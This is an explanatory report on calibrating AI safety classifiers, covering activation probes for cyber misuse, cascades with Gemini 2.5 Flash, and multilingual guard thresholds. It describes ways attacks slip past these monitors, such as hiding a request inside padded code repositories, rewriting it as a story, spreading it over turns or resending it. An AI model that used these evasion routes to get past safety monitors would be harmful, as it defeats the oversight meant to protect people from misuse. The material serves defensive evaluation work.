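The long inputs are synthetic. To make them, the researchers took a short request, had Gemini recall related code repositories, and padded the request with that code. The harmless inputs average more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the attack request is at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

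Kramár and colleagues deliberately tuned the cut-off on validation data with a different distribution from the test data. With a random split, both sets would have contained long inputs, and the test could not have shown what happens when an operator calibrates without them. The design is good for studying whether a cut-off transfers but poor for deployment, because an operator who knows that users paste in whole codebases should include some in the calibration set.

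### How the weights set the cut-off

For each possible cut-off $\tau$, Kramár and colleagues compute a weighted average of the error rates on the validation data, and choose the cut-off with the lowest average. With only two kinds of validation data, the formula is

$$\text{validation loss}(\tau) = \frac{50 \times \text{FPR}(\tau) + 5 \times \text{FNR}(\tau)}{55}$$

FPR is the share of short harmless prompts flagged, and FNR is the share of short attacks missed. One extra percentage point of false positives counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The weight of 2 for harmless security prompts doesn't appear because the validation data contains no such prompts, so that weight affects the reported test error but not the cut-off.

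The validation set has 8,283 short harmless prompts and 483 short attacks. Suppose a probe has these error rates at three cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks missed | Loss, misses weighted 5 | Loss, misses weighted 1 | Loss, misses weighted 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% (83) | 6% (29) | 1.45% | 1.10% | **2.43%** |
| 0.7 | 0.4% (33) | 10% (48) | **1.27%** | 0.59% | 3.14% |
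| 0.9 | 0.1% (8) | 20% (97) | 1.91% | **0.49%** | 5.79% |

With the paper's weights, a cut-off of 0.7 gives the lowest loss, (50 × 0.4% + 5 × 10%) / 55, or 1.27%. Lowering the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1 raises the best cut-off to 0.9, where the probe flags fewer harmless prompts but misses twice as many attacks. Raising that weight to 20 lowers the best cut-off to 0.5.

Kramár and colleagues made a change like this themselves. They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, found that the probes missed too many, and changed the weight to 5. They published both sets of results. These are the test results for the probe they selected for further experiments:

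| Error | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Short harmless prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Short harmless security prompts flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Long harmless inputs flagged | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Attacks in long inputs missed | 3.03% | 9.96% |
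| Attacks with known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |

Every false-positive rate is lower in the right-hand column and every miss rate is higher. Some of the difference may come from a different training run, since the weights also affect which run is kept. Some of the test sets are also small. All the published rates for harmless security conversations fit a set of 61, so the fall from 11.48% to 1.64% is from seven flagged conversations to one.

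### Whose errors count

The weights partly reflect a value judgement about how much harm to different people should count. A false positive inconveniences a Gemini user, while a missed attack may harm someone who has never used Gemini. No measurement can determine how many false positives are worth accepting to prevent one missed attack.

At first sight, a ratio of 50 to 5 seems to put users' convenience far above preventing attacks. But the weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks. If a share $\pi$ of prompts are attacks, the formula treats one missed attack as equivalent to this many false positives:

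$$\frac{5}{50} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

A missed attack counts as much as about ten false positives if one prompt in 100 is an attack, and as much as about 1,000 if one in 10,000 is. Kramár and colleagues mention rarity as a reason for the weights, writing that "true negatives" (apparently meaning attacks) are very rare. But they don't publish the share of attacks in Gemini's traffic, so an outsider can't work out how bad they consider a single missed attack.

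Google's researchers are more explicit about security work, where they consider occasional false positives acceptable. At the cut-off they chose, their selected probe flagged short harmless security prompts almost ten times as often as ordinary ones. Anthropic also accepted more false positives for Claude Fable 5 by giving its classifiers a wider safety margin than it gave those of earlier models.

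The weights also affect which classifier ranks highest. With suitable instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash can classify prompts itself. It answers yes or no, so it has no cut-off to adjust, and its error rates are the same in both sets of results. It ranks first of 16 classifiers when missed attacks have a weight of 5, but eighth of 15 when they have a weight of 1. In the second ranking, an attention probe that missed 92% of the attacks in long inputs comes third.

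The published test errors match the formula only if one first averages the rates within each of the three types of error and then applies the weights of 50, 5 and 2. Applying the weights to each of the nine datasets separately would give the attention probe in the main results an error of 7.3% instead of the published 3.53%. The choice of cut-off is the same either way, because the validation data has only one dataset of each type it covers.

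### What short prompts did not reveal

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reported that probes trained on synthetic data generalised robustly to varied real-world data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes can fail when input length changes. This table compares error rates on short and long inputs, with missed attacks given a weight of 5.

| Classifier | Short harmless flagged | Short attacks missed | Long harmless flagged | Long attacks missed |
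|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.05% | 13.69% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 9.98% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 9.51% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 0.7% | 8.58% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 9.74% | 1.72% | 4.76% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 9.40% | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.58% | 0.7% | 6.06% |

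The results on short inputs don't predict the failures on long ones. Applying the validation formula to the two short-input columns gives the attention probe a loss of about 1.2%, better than the selected probe's 1.4%, but the attention probe misses 87.88% of attacks in long inputs. The MultiMax probe's loss is only somewhat worse, at about 1.9%, yet it flags 82.14% of harmless long inputs.

The two probes fail in opposite directions because they combine the scores of individual tokens differently. An attention probe takes a weighted average, having learned to give more weight to the most relevant tokens. In a long input, even heavily weighted tokens can have little effect on that average. If an attack request is 20 tokens long and each token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the request still accounts for only about 2% of the total weight in an input of 900,000 tokens.

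A MultiMax probe avoids this dilution by adding up the highest token scores from several "heads", each of which learns its own way of scoring tokens. But a long harmless input has more chances than a short one to contain a high score by accident. If each stretch of 1,000 harmless tokens has a 0.1% chance of setting off the probe, independently of the others, an input of 900,000 harmless tokens has a 59% chance of a false positive.

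Kramár and colleagues also trained a probe with the averaging method but tested it with the maximum. On long inputs, it caught every attack but flagged 43.97% of the harmless inputs.

By the paper's own measure, the 20-head MultiMax probe has a weighted test error of 38.14%, whereas a program that never flagged anything would have an error of about 8.8%. An appendix confusingly lists validation examples for long inputs, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, but the long harmless inputs probably did not influence the cut-off at a weight of 50, because the procedure would then hardly have chosen one that flagged four-fifths of them.

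### Choosing among 100 training runs

Kramár and colleagues also used the validation data to choose among training runs. A probe's weights start as random numbers, so two runs on the same data can produce different probes. They trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the run with the lowest validation loss.

This reduced the weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across designs, compared with using the run whose validation loss was in the middle, although the median reduction was only 0.3 points. The choice of design mattered far more, since the error with the middle run was 6.4% for the averaged linear probe and under 3% for the best designs.

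Often, one of the other 99 runs would have done much better on the test. The attention probe's chosen run had a test error of 3.5%, and its best run had 1.8%. For a linear probe that takes the maximum of a moving average, the chosen run had an error of 8.6%, slightly worse than the middling run's 8.4%, and the best run had 4.7%. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen run closer to the best one. That seems likely for the attention probe, since two runs that do equally well on short prompts can differ greatly on long inputs, and the validation loss doesn't reflect that difference.

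### Three fixes for long inputs

One fix is to change the probe's design. The selected probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. A short attack can dominate the average in its own window, and a single odd token is less likely to cause a false positive. Although it was trained only on short data, this probe missed 3.03% of attacks in long inputs and flagged 1.23% of harmless inputs. Kramár and colleagues also simulated repeating the whole process of training 100 runs and keeping one. This design beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time.

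Another good design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. This design's results on long inputs are less independent than the selected probe's, because the scores that guided the search included some long data.

A more direct fix is to train on long inputs, which cut the attention probe's misses on them from 87.88% to 1.34%, with a false-positive rate of 1.17%. But training cost 22 times as much, largely because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit into the memory of the chips that train the probe. Validating on long inputs would not require training on them. Kramár and colleagues had already computed long-input activations for the test, and could have used some of them to choose cut-offs and runs.

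The last fix is a cascade, which passes uncertain cases to a language model. Anthropic had also found in 2025 that probes work well as the first stage of such a system. Google's version uses two cut-offs. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below the lower cut-off and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between.

To find the best pair of cut-offs, the researchers start by sending every prompt to Flash. They then move the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring prompts to the probe in groups, each time choosing the group that adds the least error per Flash call avoided. At first the total error can fall, because the probe is sometimes right when Flash is wrong. For intermediate budgets, the method may mix two pairs of cut-offs at random, but the pair with the lowest error needs no randomness. This helps security because attackers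 could exploit a random system by resending a prompt until it got through.

The cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone when Flash decided about 8% of cases. It could also beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. But the error bars are wide, and most overlap. The researchers also plotted results for different cut-offs directly on the test data, which they considered unproblematic because they varied only one setting.

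A confidence-based cascade can correct a probe's errors only when the probe's confidence is low. If padding gives an attack a score far below the lower cut-off, the cascade doesn't send it to Flash. Flash also flagged 14.09% of short harmless security prompts, about twice the selected probe's rate, so security workers may not benefit when their prompts are sent to Flash.

None of these fixes helped as much with the other kinds of data missing from validation. The selected probe still missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, and its training data contained only 41 such attacks. It also missed 42.46% of attacks rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

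### What outsiders still cannot see

Kramár and colleagues published more about their validation data than most developers do, but they did not release the cyber datasets. Outsiders can test the same probe designs on an open model and 12 public datasets, as the researchers did in an appendix. The ordinary attention probe was among the best in that test because the training and test data came from the same sources. A team that relied on this public comparison might therefore choose the probe that missed 87.88% of attacks in long inputs.

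The paper also doesn't disclose the cut-off that Google uses in production, or whether Google chose it with the same weights. It says only that a probe can trigger a "misuse mitigation", which could be anything from a refusal to an account review. The production data may differ too. Google says elsewhere that it uses intelligence about malicious activity to strengthen its classifiers, and real attacks may look quite unlike examples written by experts.

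Google's safeguards have also changed since the experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*, a blog post by Future AGI, which sells its own safeguards, describes three layers of protection around the newer Gemini 4 Argon: smaller models that screen requests and the conversation so far, probes that read the model's activations, and a monitor that can stop an agent partway through a task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers tests of these safeguards against cyber misuse.

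The paper doesn't break down its results by type of customer, although a hospital's security team, a student and a hobbyist may send very different prompts. Google has since begun to treat some customers differently. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that a select group of security defenders got the model first, through Google's Fairwind Program. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reports that they use it without the cyber guardrails, and that developers, businesses and consumers were to get access later. Exempting vetted defenders spares them the false positives without letting more attacks through from everyone else. Students and independent researchers outside the programme still face those false positives, though they have the same reasons to ask about exploits.

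The paper also doesn't name the languages of its prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the low false-positive rates it reports hold for people who write in Bangla or Thai.

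## English thresholds applied to thirteen other languages

A developer who calibrates a classifier on English prompts and releases it worldwide assumes that its scores mean the same thing in Thai or Swahili. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to choose from a list of options and give each one a probability. A decision model might pick the tool an assistant should use, or judge whether a request is harmful. The software around it accepts the top answer if its probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise escalates the question or gives no answer.

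Developers build these models on multilingual base models, but the public tests on their leaderboard, the Decision Index, are only in English. Du and colleagues tested 25 of the leaderboard's top 27 open models in English and 13 other languages.

### The same questions in each language

Du and colleagues used parallel items, meaning the same questions in different languages, so that a gap in accuracy between English and Tamil, for example, would not simply reflect different questions. They matched 1,880 English items from 19 families of benchmarks with 23,746 versions in the other languages. People wrote or translated 64% of those versions, the benchmarks' creators machine-translated 15%, and Du and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate the remaining 21%.

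They then compared the change in accuracy from English with the change in confidence, the average probability a model gives its chosen answer. A fall in accuracy does less damage if confidence also falls, because more of the doubtful answers then drop below the threshold.

| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers at the English threshold |
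|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| Spanish | −1.8 | −0.9 | 93.4% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

Accuracy fell for every model in every language, and confidence fell about half as much. In English, average confidence was only 0.4 points above accuracy, so most of the overconfidence appeared when the language changed.

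### Twice as many accepted errors

For the last column, Du and colleagues set each model's threshold at the lowest value where 95% of its accepted English answers were correct, then used the same threshold for the other languages. At these thresholds, the models accepted an average of 85% of their English answers and 80% of their Tamil answers. For 1,000 questions, that works out roughly as follows.

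| Questions | Threshold | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong | Answers not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 850 | 43 | 150 |
| Tamil | English | 800 | 80 | 200 |
| Tamil | Tamil | 600 | 30 | 400 |

The software holds back more of the Tamil answers, but far too few. An operator who looked only at the share of accepted answers would see it fall slightly, from 85% to 80%, and would not know that the errors had doubled.

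The last row shows a threshold that restores 95% accuracy in Tamil but accepts only 60% of answers. This is partly because there are more wrong answers to exclude and partly because confidence is worse at separating them from correct ones. The AUROC for that separation was 0.895 on the English versions of these questions and 0.853 on the Tamil ones, and changing the threshold can't improve it.

Setting a threshold for each language also requires labelled examples. With 50 labelled items per language, the new thresholds gave 93.7% accuracy on other items, averaged over the 13 languages. Accuracy rose to 94.7% with 200 items and 94.9% with 500. These figures average 200 random draws, so an operator with a single unlucky set of 50 could do much worse. Labelling 500 items per language means 6,500 labels, which is not a large expense for a company that serves all 13 languages, though finding competent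 labellers may be harder than paying them.

The Tamil average also combines two different groups of models. The eight models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. One developer had a model in each group; the one built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.0 points and the other lost 3.0. Leaderboard rank is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses in Tamil, since the second-ranked model, GLiDE-27B, lost 13.6 points.

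Fine-tuning on Tamil data helps only partly. When Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8 on 24,000 English items, it lost 19.6 points in Tamil. Replacing 2,000 of those items with Tamil ones reduced the loss to 13.9 points, and replacing 8,000 reduced it to 11.9. Google's Gemma 4 lost only 3.9 points before any such training. For an operator with many Tamil users, the choice of base model matters more than fine-tuning.

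### Results on safety questions

The threshold figures cover 15 kinds of task, including mathematics and reading comprehension. Only two of them concern safety, so the figures don't give the error rate of a safety filter in Tamil or Swahili. Four of the parallel benchmark families test safety. On the safety tasks, accuracy fell by 4.3 points outside English and confidence by 1.3, a larger mismatch than across all tasks.

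| Benchmark | What the model judges | English accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuardPrompts | Harmful requests | 90.8% | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| SEA-SafeguardBench | Harmful requests | 89.6% | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| MultiJail | Harmful requests | 84.0% | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| RTP-LX | Toxicity | 56.6% | −6.1 | −1.3 |

Swahili had by far the worst safety results. Accuracy fell by 15 points, and overconfidence grew by 11.6 points, more than for any other combination of language and task type. Much of this comes from RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts that native speakers translated and adapted. Accuracy on RTP-LX fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai.

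The models were right only 56.6% of the time in English, so the 37-point fall leaves them at about 20% in Swahili, much worse than random guessing if the question has two answers. Models would score that low if they called most of the toxic Swahili prompts harmless. But the low English score suggests that the models and the benchmark's labellers already had different standards of toxicity. Although the fall is good evidence that the models treat Swahili text differently, it is a poor estimate of how much protection a well-designed filter would lose.

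Tamil, the worst language overall, lost only 5 points on safety. GPT-6 Astra translated the Tamil toxicity items, whereas people translated the Swahili ones, so the small loss is probably not due to the models understanding harm better in Tamil.

### Translated test sets hide part of the problem

To measure how much the translator matters, Du and colleagues ran all 25 models on Belebele, a reading test, and XNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Each model answered the same questions in the English original, the benchmark's own human translation, and a new translation by GPT-6 Astra.

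| Questions | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, 13 languages | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| Belebele, Tamil only | 98.8% | 83.5% | 92.6% |
| XNLI, 10 languages | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
| XNLI, Vietnamese only | 91.2% | 76.8% | 86.2% |

The models scored higher on the version translated by a language model in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. In Tamil, the accuracy lost on Belebele shrank from 15.3 points to 6.2. Overconfidence also shrank. A developer who had a language model translate an English validation set would therefore see a smaller problem than one who paid translators, and might decide the English threshold was good enough.

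Du and colleagues suggest that such translations stay close to the English source, which makes them easier for models that learned mostly from English. Alternatively, some human translations may contain mistakes that make a question harder or even unanswerable, in which case the language model's version would be the fairer test. No native speaker reviewed the new translations, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Neither kind of translation is ideal for calibration, though, because real users don't compose their messages in English first.

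Unlike these two benchmarks, PolyGuardPrompts is about safety, and it shows a similar pattern. Accuracy fell by 4.4 to 7.5 points in the eight languages into which its creators had translated the prompts. Du and colleagues added five more languages with GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 to 1.9 points in four of these, but by 6.8 in Tamil.

Many developers of multilingual guards rely on translated tests. *Exstill* (2026) lists several common ones, including PolyGuardPrompts, an English test set translated into 17 languages. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) describes a guard that was trained on 13 languages and covers 100. Bansal and Mishra tested it outside English on six benchmarks machine-translated by systems that included GPT-4o and older ones. These translations may not raise the guard's scores as much as GPT-6 Astra's would, because Du and colleagues' models had slightly *larger*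 losses on items that benchmark creators had machine-translated than on human translations, although on different tasks.

Checking translations raises the same calibration problem. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, keeps only translations that an automatic quality score rates at 70% or more. Native speakers of Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo helped set that cut-off by judging 20 translations per language. The developers applied the same cut-off to the remaining languages, for which they had no native validators, and they acknowledge that it may not be valid for them.

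### Temperature scaling

A threshold for each language changes which answers the software accepts but leaves the stated probabilities as they are. Temperature scaling, which Liu and colleagues had tried on guard models, corrects the probabilities themselves. Guo and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as a one-parameter version of an older method, Platt scaling. If a model gives option $o$ the probability $p(o)$, the corrected probability is

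$$p_T(o) = \frac{p(o)^{1/T}}{\sum_{o'} p(o')^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options. For a guard with two labels, this simply takes the odds to the power $1/T$. A score of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1. With a temperature of 2, the odds become $\sqrt{19}$ to 1, or about 4.4 to 1, and the score becomes 0.81.

The developer chooses $T$ by finding the value that makes the correct labels in a calibration set most probable overall. When there are only two labels, the method can't change which of two messages scores higher, so a cut-off of 0.81 after the correction would flag the same messages as a cut-off of 0.95 before it.

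For each of 13 other languages, Du and colleagues compared a temperature fitted on 500 English items with one fitted on 500 items in that language. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in those languages.

| Base model | Number of models | Uncorrected | English temperature | Language's own temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 13 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.8 | 8 | 4.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
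| Qwen3.5 | 2 | 4.8% | 13.6% | 8.9% |
| Mixed | 2 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| All | 25 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 2.9% |

The English temperature helped the two largest groups, though less than the languages' own temperatures did. It nearly tripled the ECE for the two Qwen3.5 models, and no single temperature worked for them. The main difficulty was again getting enough labels. With only 50 labels per language, the average ECE was 4.1%, no better than with no correction.

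On average, applying the English temperature to the other languages took the models from 2.7 points overconfident to 2.1 points underconfident. The two Qwen3.5 models could account for up to half of that underconfidence. The English threshold erred in the opposite direction, by being too lenient, but that experiment used the same questions in every language. The temperatures seem to come from everything available in each language, including local exams and other material with no English counterpart. On that larger collection, the models' uncorrected ECE was higher in English, at 5.2%, than in the other languages. The English temperature probably corrected for the particular mix of English benchmarks as well as for the models' overconfidence, and that mix is different in a language such as Tamil.

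### Calibration within groups

An operator with users in many languages might instead pool all their messages and calibrate once. This can produce a score that is right on average and wrong for everyone. Suppose that 1,000 messages score 0.8:

| Language | Messages scoring 0.8 | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 600 | 510 | 85% |
| Spanish | 300 | 225 | 75% |
| Tamil | 100 | 65 | 65% |
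| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The score is perfectly calibrated on the pooled messages, but too low for English and too high for Spanish and Tamil. Its calibration also holds only for this mix of languages. If there were 600 messages in Tamil and 100 in English, instead of the reverse, 70% of the messages scored 0.8 would be harmful.

Calibration within groups rules this out. It requires that for every score $s$ and every group $g$,

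$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{score} = s,\ \text{group} = g) = s$$

Given enough labels, an operator can get close to calibration in each language by fitting a separate correction for each one, but someone has to choose which groups get a correction. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every possible group. A score that is calibrated for Hindi as a whole can still be miscalibrated for Hindi in Latin script, or for teenagers who write Hindi.

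Kleinberg and colleagues proved a further limit. They were writing partly about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Critics had shown that its errors fell unevenly on Black and white defendants, and defenders had replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both. Kleinberg and colleagues asked when a score can meet three conditions:

- it is calibrated within each group,
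- harmless cases have the same average score in each group,
- harmful cases have the same average score in each group.

Their answer is that this is possible only if the score predicts perfectly or if harm is equally common in the groups. A short calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the share of messages in a language that are harmful, $x$ the average score of the harmless ones, and $y$ the average score of the harmful ones. If the score is calibrated, its average over all messages must equal $p$, so

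$$p = (1-p)\,x + p\,y \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{x}{1-y}$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in two languages, $p$ must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect ($x = 0$ and $y = 1$). For example, if 10% of messages are harmful in one language and 2% in another, and harmful messages average 0.7 in both, then harmless messages must average 0.033 in the first language and 0.006 in the second. People who write harmless messages in the first language get scores more than five times as high on average because other people writing in that language send harmful messages more often.

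Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can meet all three conditions, even approximately, only if it is close to one of the two special cases. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) reports that calibration still causes problems when only a weighted sum of the error rates has to match across groups, rather than each rate separately. However, *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) shows that a score can be calibrated within each group and have the same AUROC in each, so an operator can reasonably ask for both.

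Choosing thresholds involves a similar trade-off. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) covers detectors of hidden marks in AI-written text. It compares a global threshold, set on pooled unmarked text from all languages, with a separate threshold for each language. Separate thresholds can give every language the same false-positive rate. But if safety scores are calibrated within each language, an operator using separate thresholds may block a message in one language and allow an equally likely harmful message in another.

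### A cheaper repair, when the ranking survives

Five hundred labels per language may be more than some detectors need. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) studied three open chat models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text online, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer.

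Aziz and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the models don't recognise harm in Swahili. They compared the models' internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts in ten well-resourced languages, and used the average difference to score prompts for harmfulness. The score also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of them. But harmful prompts in poorly resourced languages scored lower, so a threshold set on the well-resourced languages missed many of them. One or two harmful examples and the same number of harmless ones from the target language were often enough to improve the threshold.

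The repair sometimes carried over to other languages. Aziz and colleagues gave a classifier examples from one low-resource language and tested it on the others.

| Chat model | F1 on the same language | F1 on the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.843 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 | 0.628 |

The language of the examples made little difference for Gemma but a large one for Llama. An operator would have needed labels in several languages to know this.

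The gap between four labels and 500 comes partly from different goals. Aziz and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1, which a rough correction of the score level can find if the two kinds of prompt are well separated. Holding accepted answers to 95% accuracy, or false positives to 0.1%, depends on the few cases near the threshold, and four examples provide almost no information about those. The ranking had also become worse in Du and colleagues' tests.

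### Guard models built for many languages

Developers have also tried to solve the problem in training. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, list PolyGuard's reported coverage as 17 languages and Qwen3Guard's as 119. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard whose training data has both safe and unsafe prompts in 46 languages. The balance is meant to prevent a shortcut like those Fomin found in English detectors. If most of the Swahili in the training data came from attacks, the guard could learn to treat Swahili itself as a sign of an attack.

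Developers' own results can look even across languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of about 0.88 over 11 languages, with limited variation between them. It also treats the small difference between its prompt and response results as confirmation that the threshold is calibrated. F1 can't confirm that, because a guard can have the same F1 in two languages while flagging too much in one and too little in the other.

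Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a moderation company, report both kinds of error. They tested five open systems in 11 languages on sentences that native speakers had written or checked. These include hateful sentences without slurs or swearing, and harmless sentences that look hateful, such as those that quote an insult in order to condemn it. The table gives results for the two strongest systems.

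| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both guards flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi, so anyone who saw only false-positive rates would wrongly conclude that Hindi speakers got the best treatment. The error rates by language that large platforms must publish in the European Union could mislead readers in the same way if the figures cover only one kind of error.

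These guards were built to classify requests to chatbots, and deliberately deceptive sentences are a hard test, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, and the differences between languages are more informative. Qwen3Guard's AUROC was 0.84 in English but 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi, barely better than chance. The smallest Qwen3Guard scored 0.55 and 0.54 in those two languages, so the larger model was hardly better there, although it was much better in the other nine. A new threshold would not help Hindi speakers much, since the guard would catch more hate only by flagging far more harmless sentences.

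A simpler toxicity classifier in the same study had different error rates across languages at a single threshold. Its typical score for the harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a cut-off of 0.5, it flagged 41.9% of the harmless French sentences and missed 54.3% of the hateful ones. In Portuguese, those rates were 57.8% and 24.6%.

Differences between languages can also be noise. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages, each with a true error rate of 10%. With 100 test cases per language, the gap between the best and worst still averaged 9.2 points, and with 400 it averaged 4.6. Noise doesn't explain Du and colleagues' main result, because the 95% interval for Tamil's accuracy at the English threshold runs from 88.9% to 91.2%, well below 95%. But an operator with 50 labels per language has only weak evidence about which language is worst.

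### Models that are weaker in English

Some chat models are less safe in English than in other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent the harmful prompts in MultiJail, in ten languages, to 61 configurations of commercial chat models, each a model with particular settings for how randomly it chooses words. Twenty-two configurations failed most often in English: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. The Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. GPT models more often followed the expected pattern, failing most often in Swahili or Javanese.

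Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok's results arose because it doesn't understand Bengali well enough to give a harmful answer. They found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of its responses, and correcting for it changed the failure rates by less than one point. On a second dataset, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, although they were not all the same ones.

The count overstates the number of models, because Zhang and colleagues tested each model with up to four settings. They also measured what chat models refuse to answer, while Du and colleagues measured confidence thresholds, so the results don't conflict directly. But they are a reason not to make the threshold stricter by a fixed amount for every language other than English, because for some models that would add false positives in languages where the model is already safer.

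### Dialects and mixed languages

Even within English, one threshold can affect people differently. Sabadin and colleagues cite 2019 research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. The training labels were part of the cause, since people were less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning its likely dialect. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, an open toxicity model, scored text in African American English 1.8 times as high on average as text in standard American English.

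Unfamiliar writing doesn't fully explain such gaps. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators on prompts in several dialects and prompts with a comparable number of random typos. The typos hardly changed the results, but some dialects changed them a lot. Indian English, which also differs from standard English, had almost no effect, so the filters seem to react to features of particular dialects.

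A separate threshold for each language can't correct this, because all these dialects count as English. It is also unclear which threshold should apply to messages that mix Hindi and English, which many people write. Sabadin and colleagues note that most safety tests contain no mixed-language text, so an operator who wanted to calibrate on such messages would have to collect and label them first.

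## Recalibrating safety classifiers after deployment

An operator who starts with the wrong calibration data can collect better data later. Researchers have recalibrated Perspective for individual platforms and decision models for individual languages. If such corrections were always possible, the first choice of data would matter much less, but they require someone to notice that the classifier has stopped working and someone to label new examples.

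*Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a case where both happened. Zhang and Ren built a self-harm detector for IBM's guardrail software using 40,000 Reddit posts. They counted posts from a forum about suicide as self-harm and posts from a forum for teenagers as harmless. When the detector did badly on 20,000 items from internal logs of people using language models, they retrained it.

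| Measure | Reddit test posts | Chatbot logs | Chatbot logs, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that were correct | 98.1% | 30.2% | 82.2% |
| Self-harm items caught | 96.0% | 36.0% | 93.3% |
| Harmless items flagged | 1.77% | 0.37% | 0.09% |

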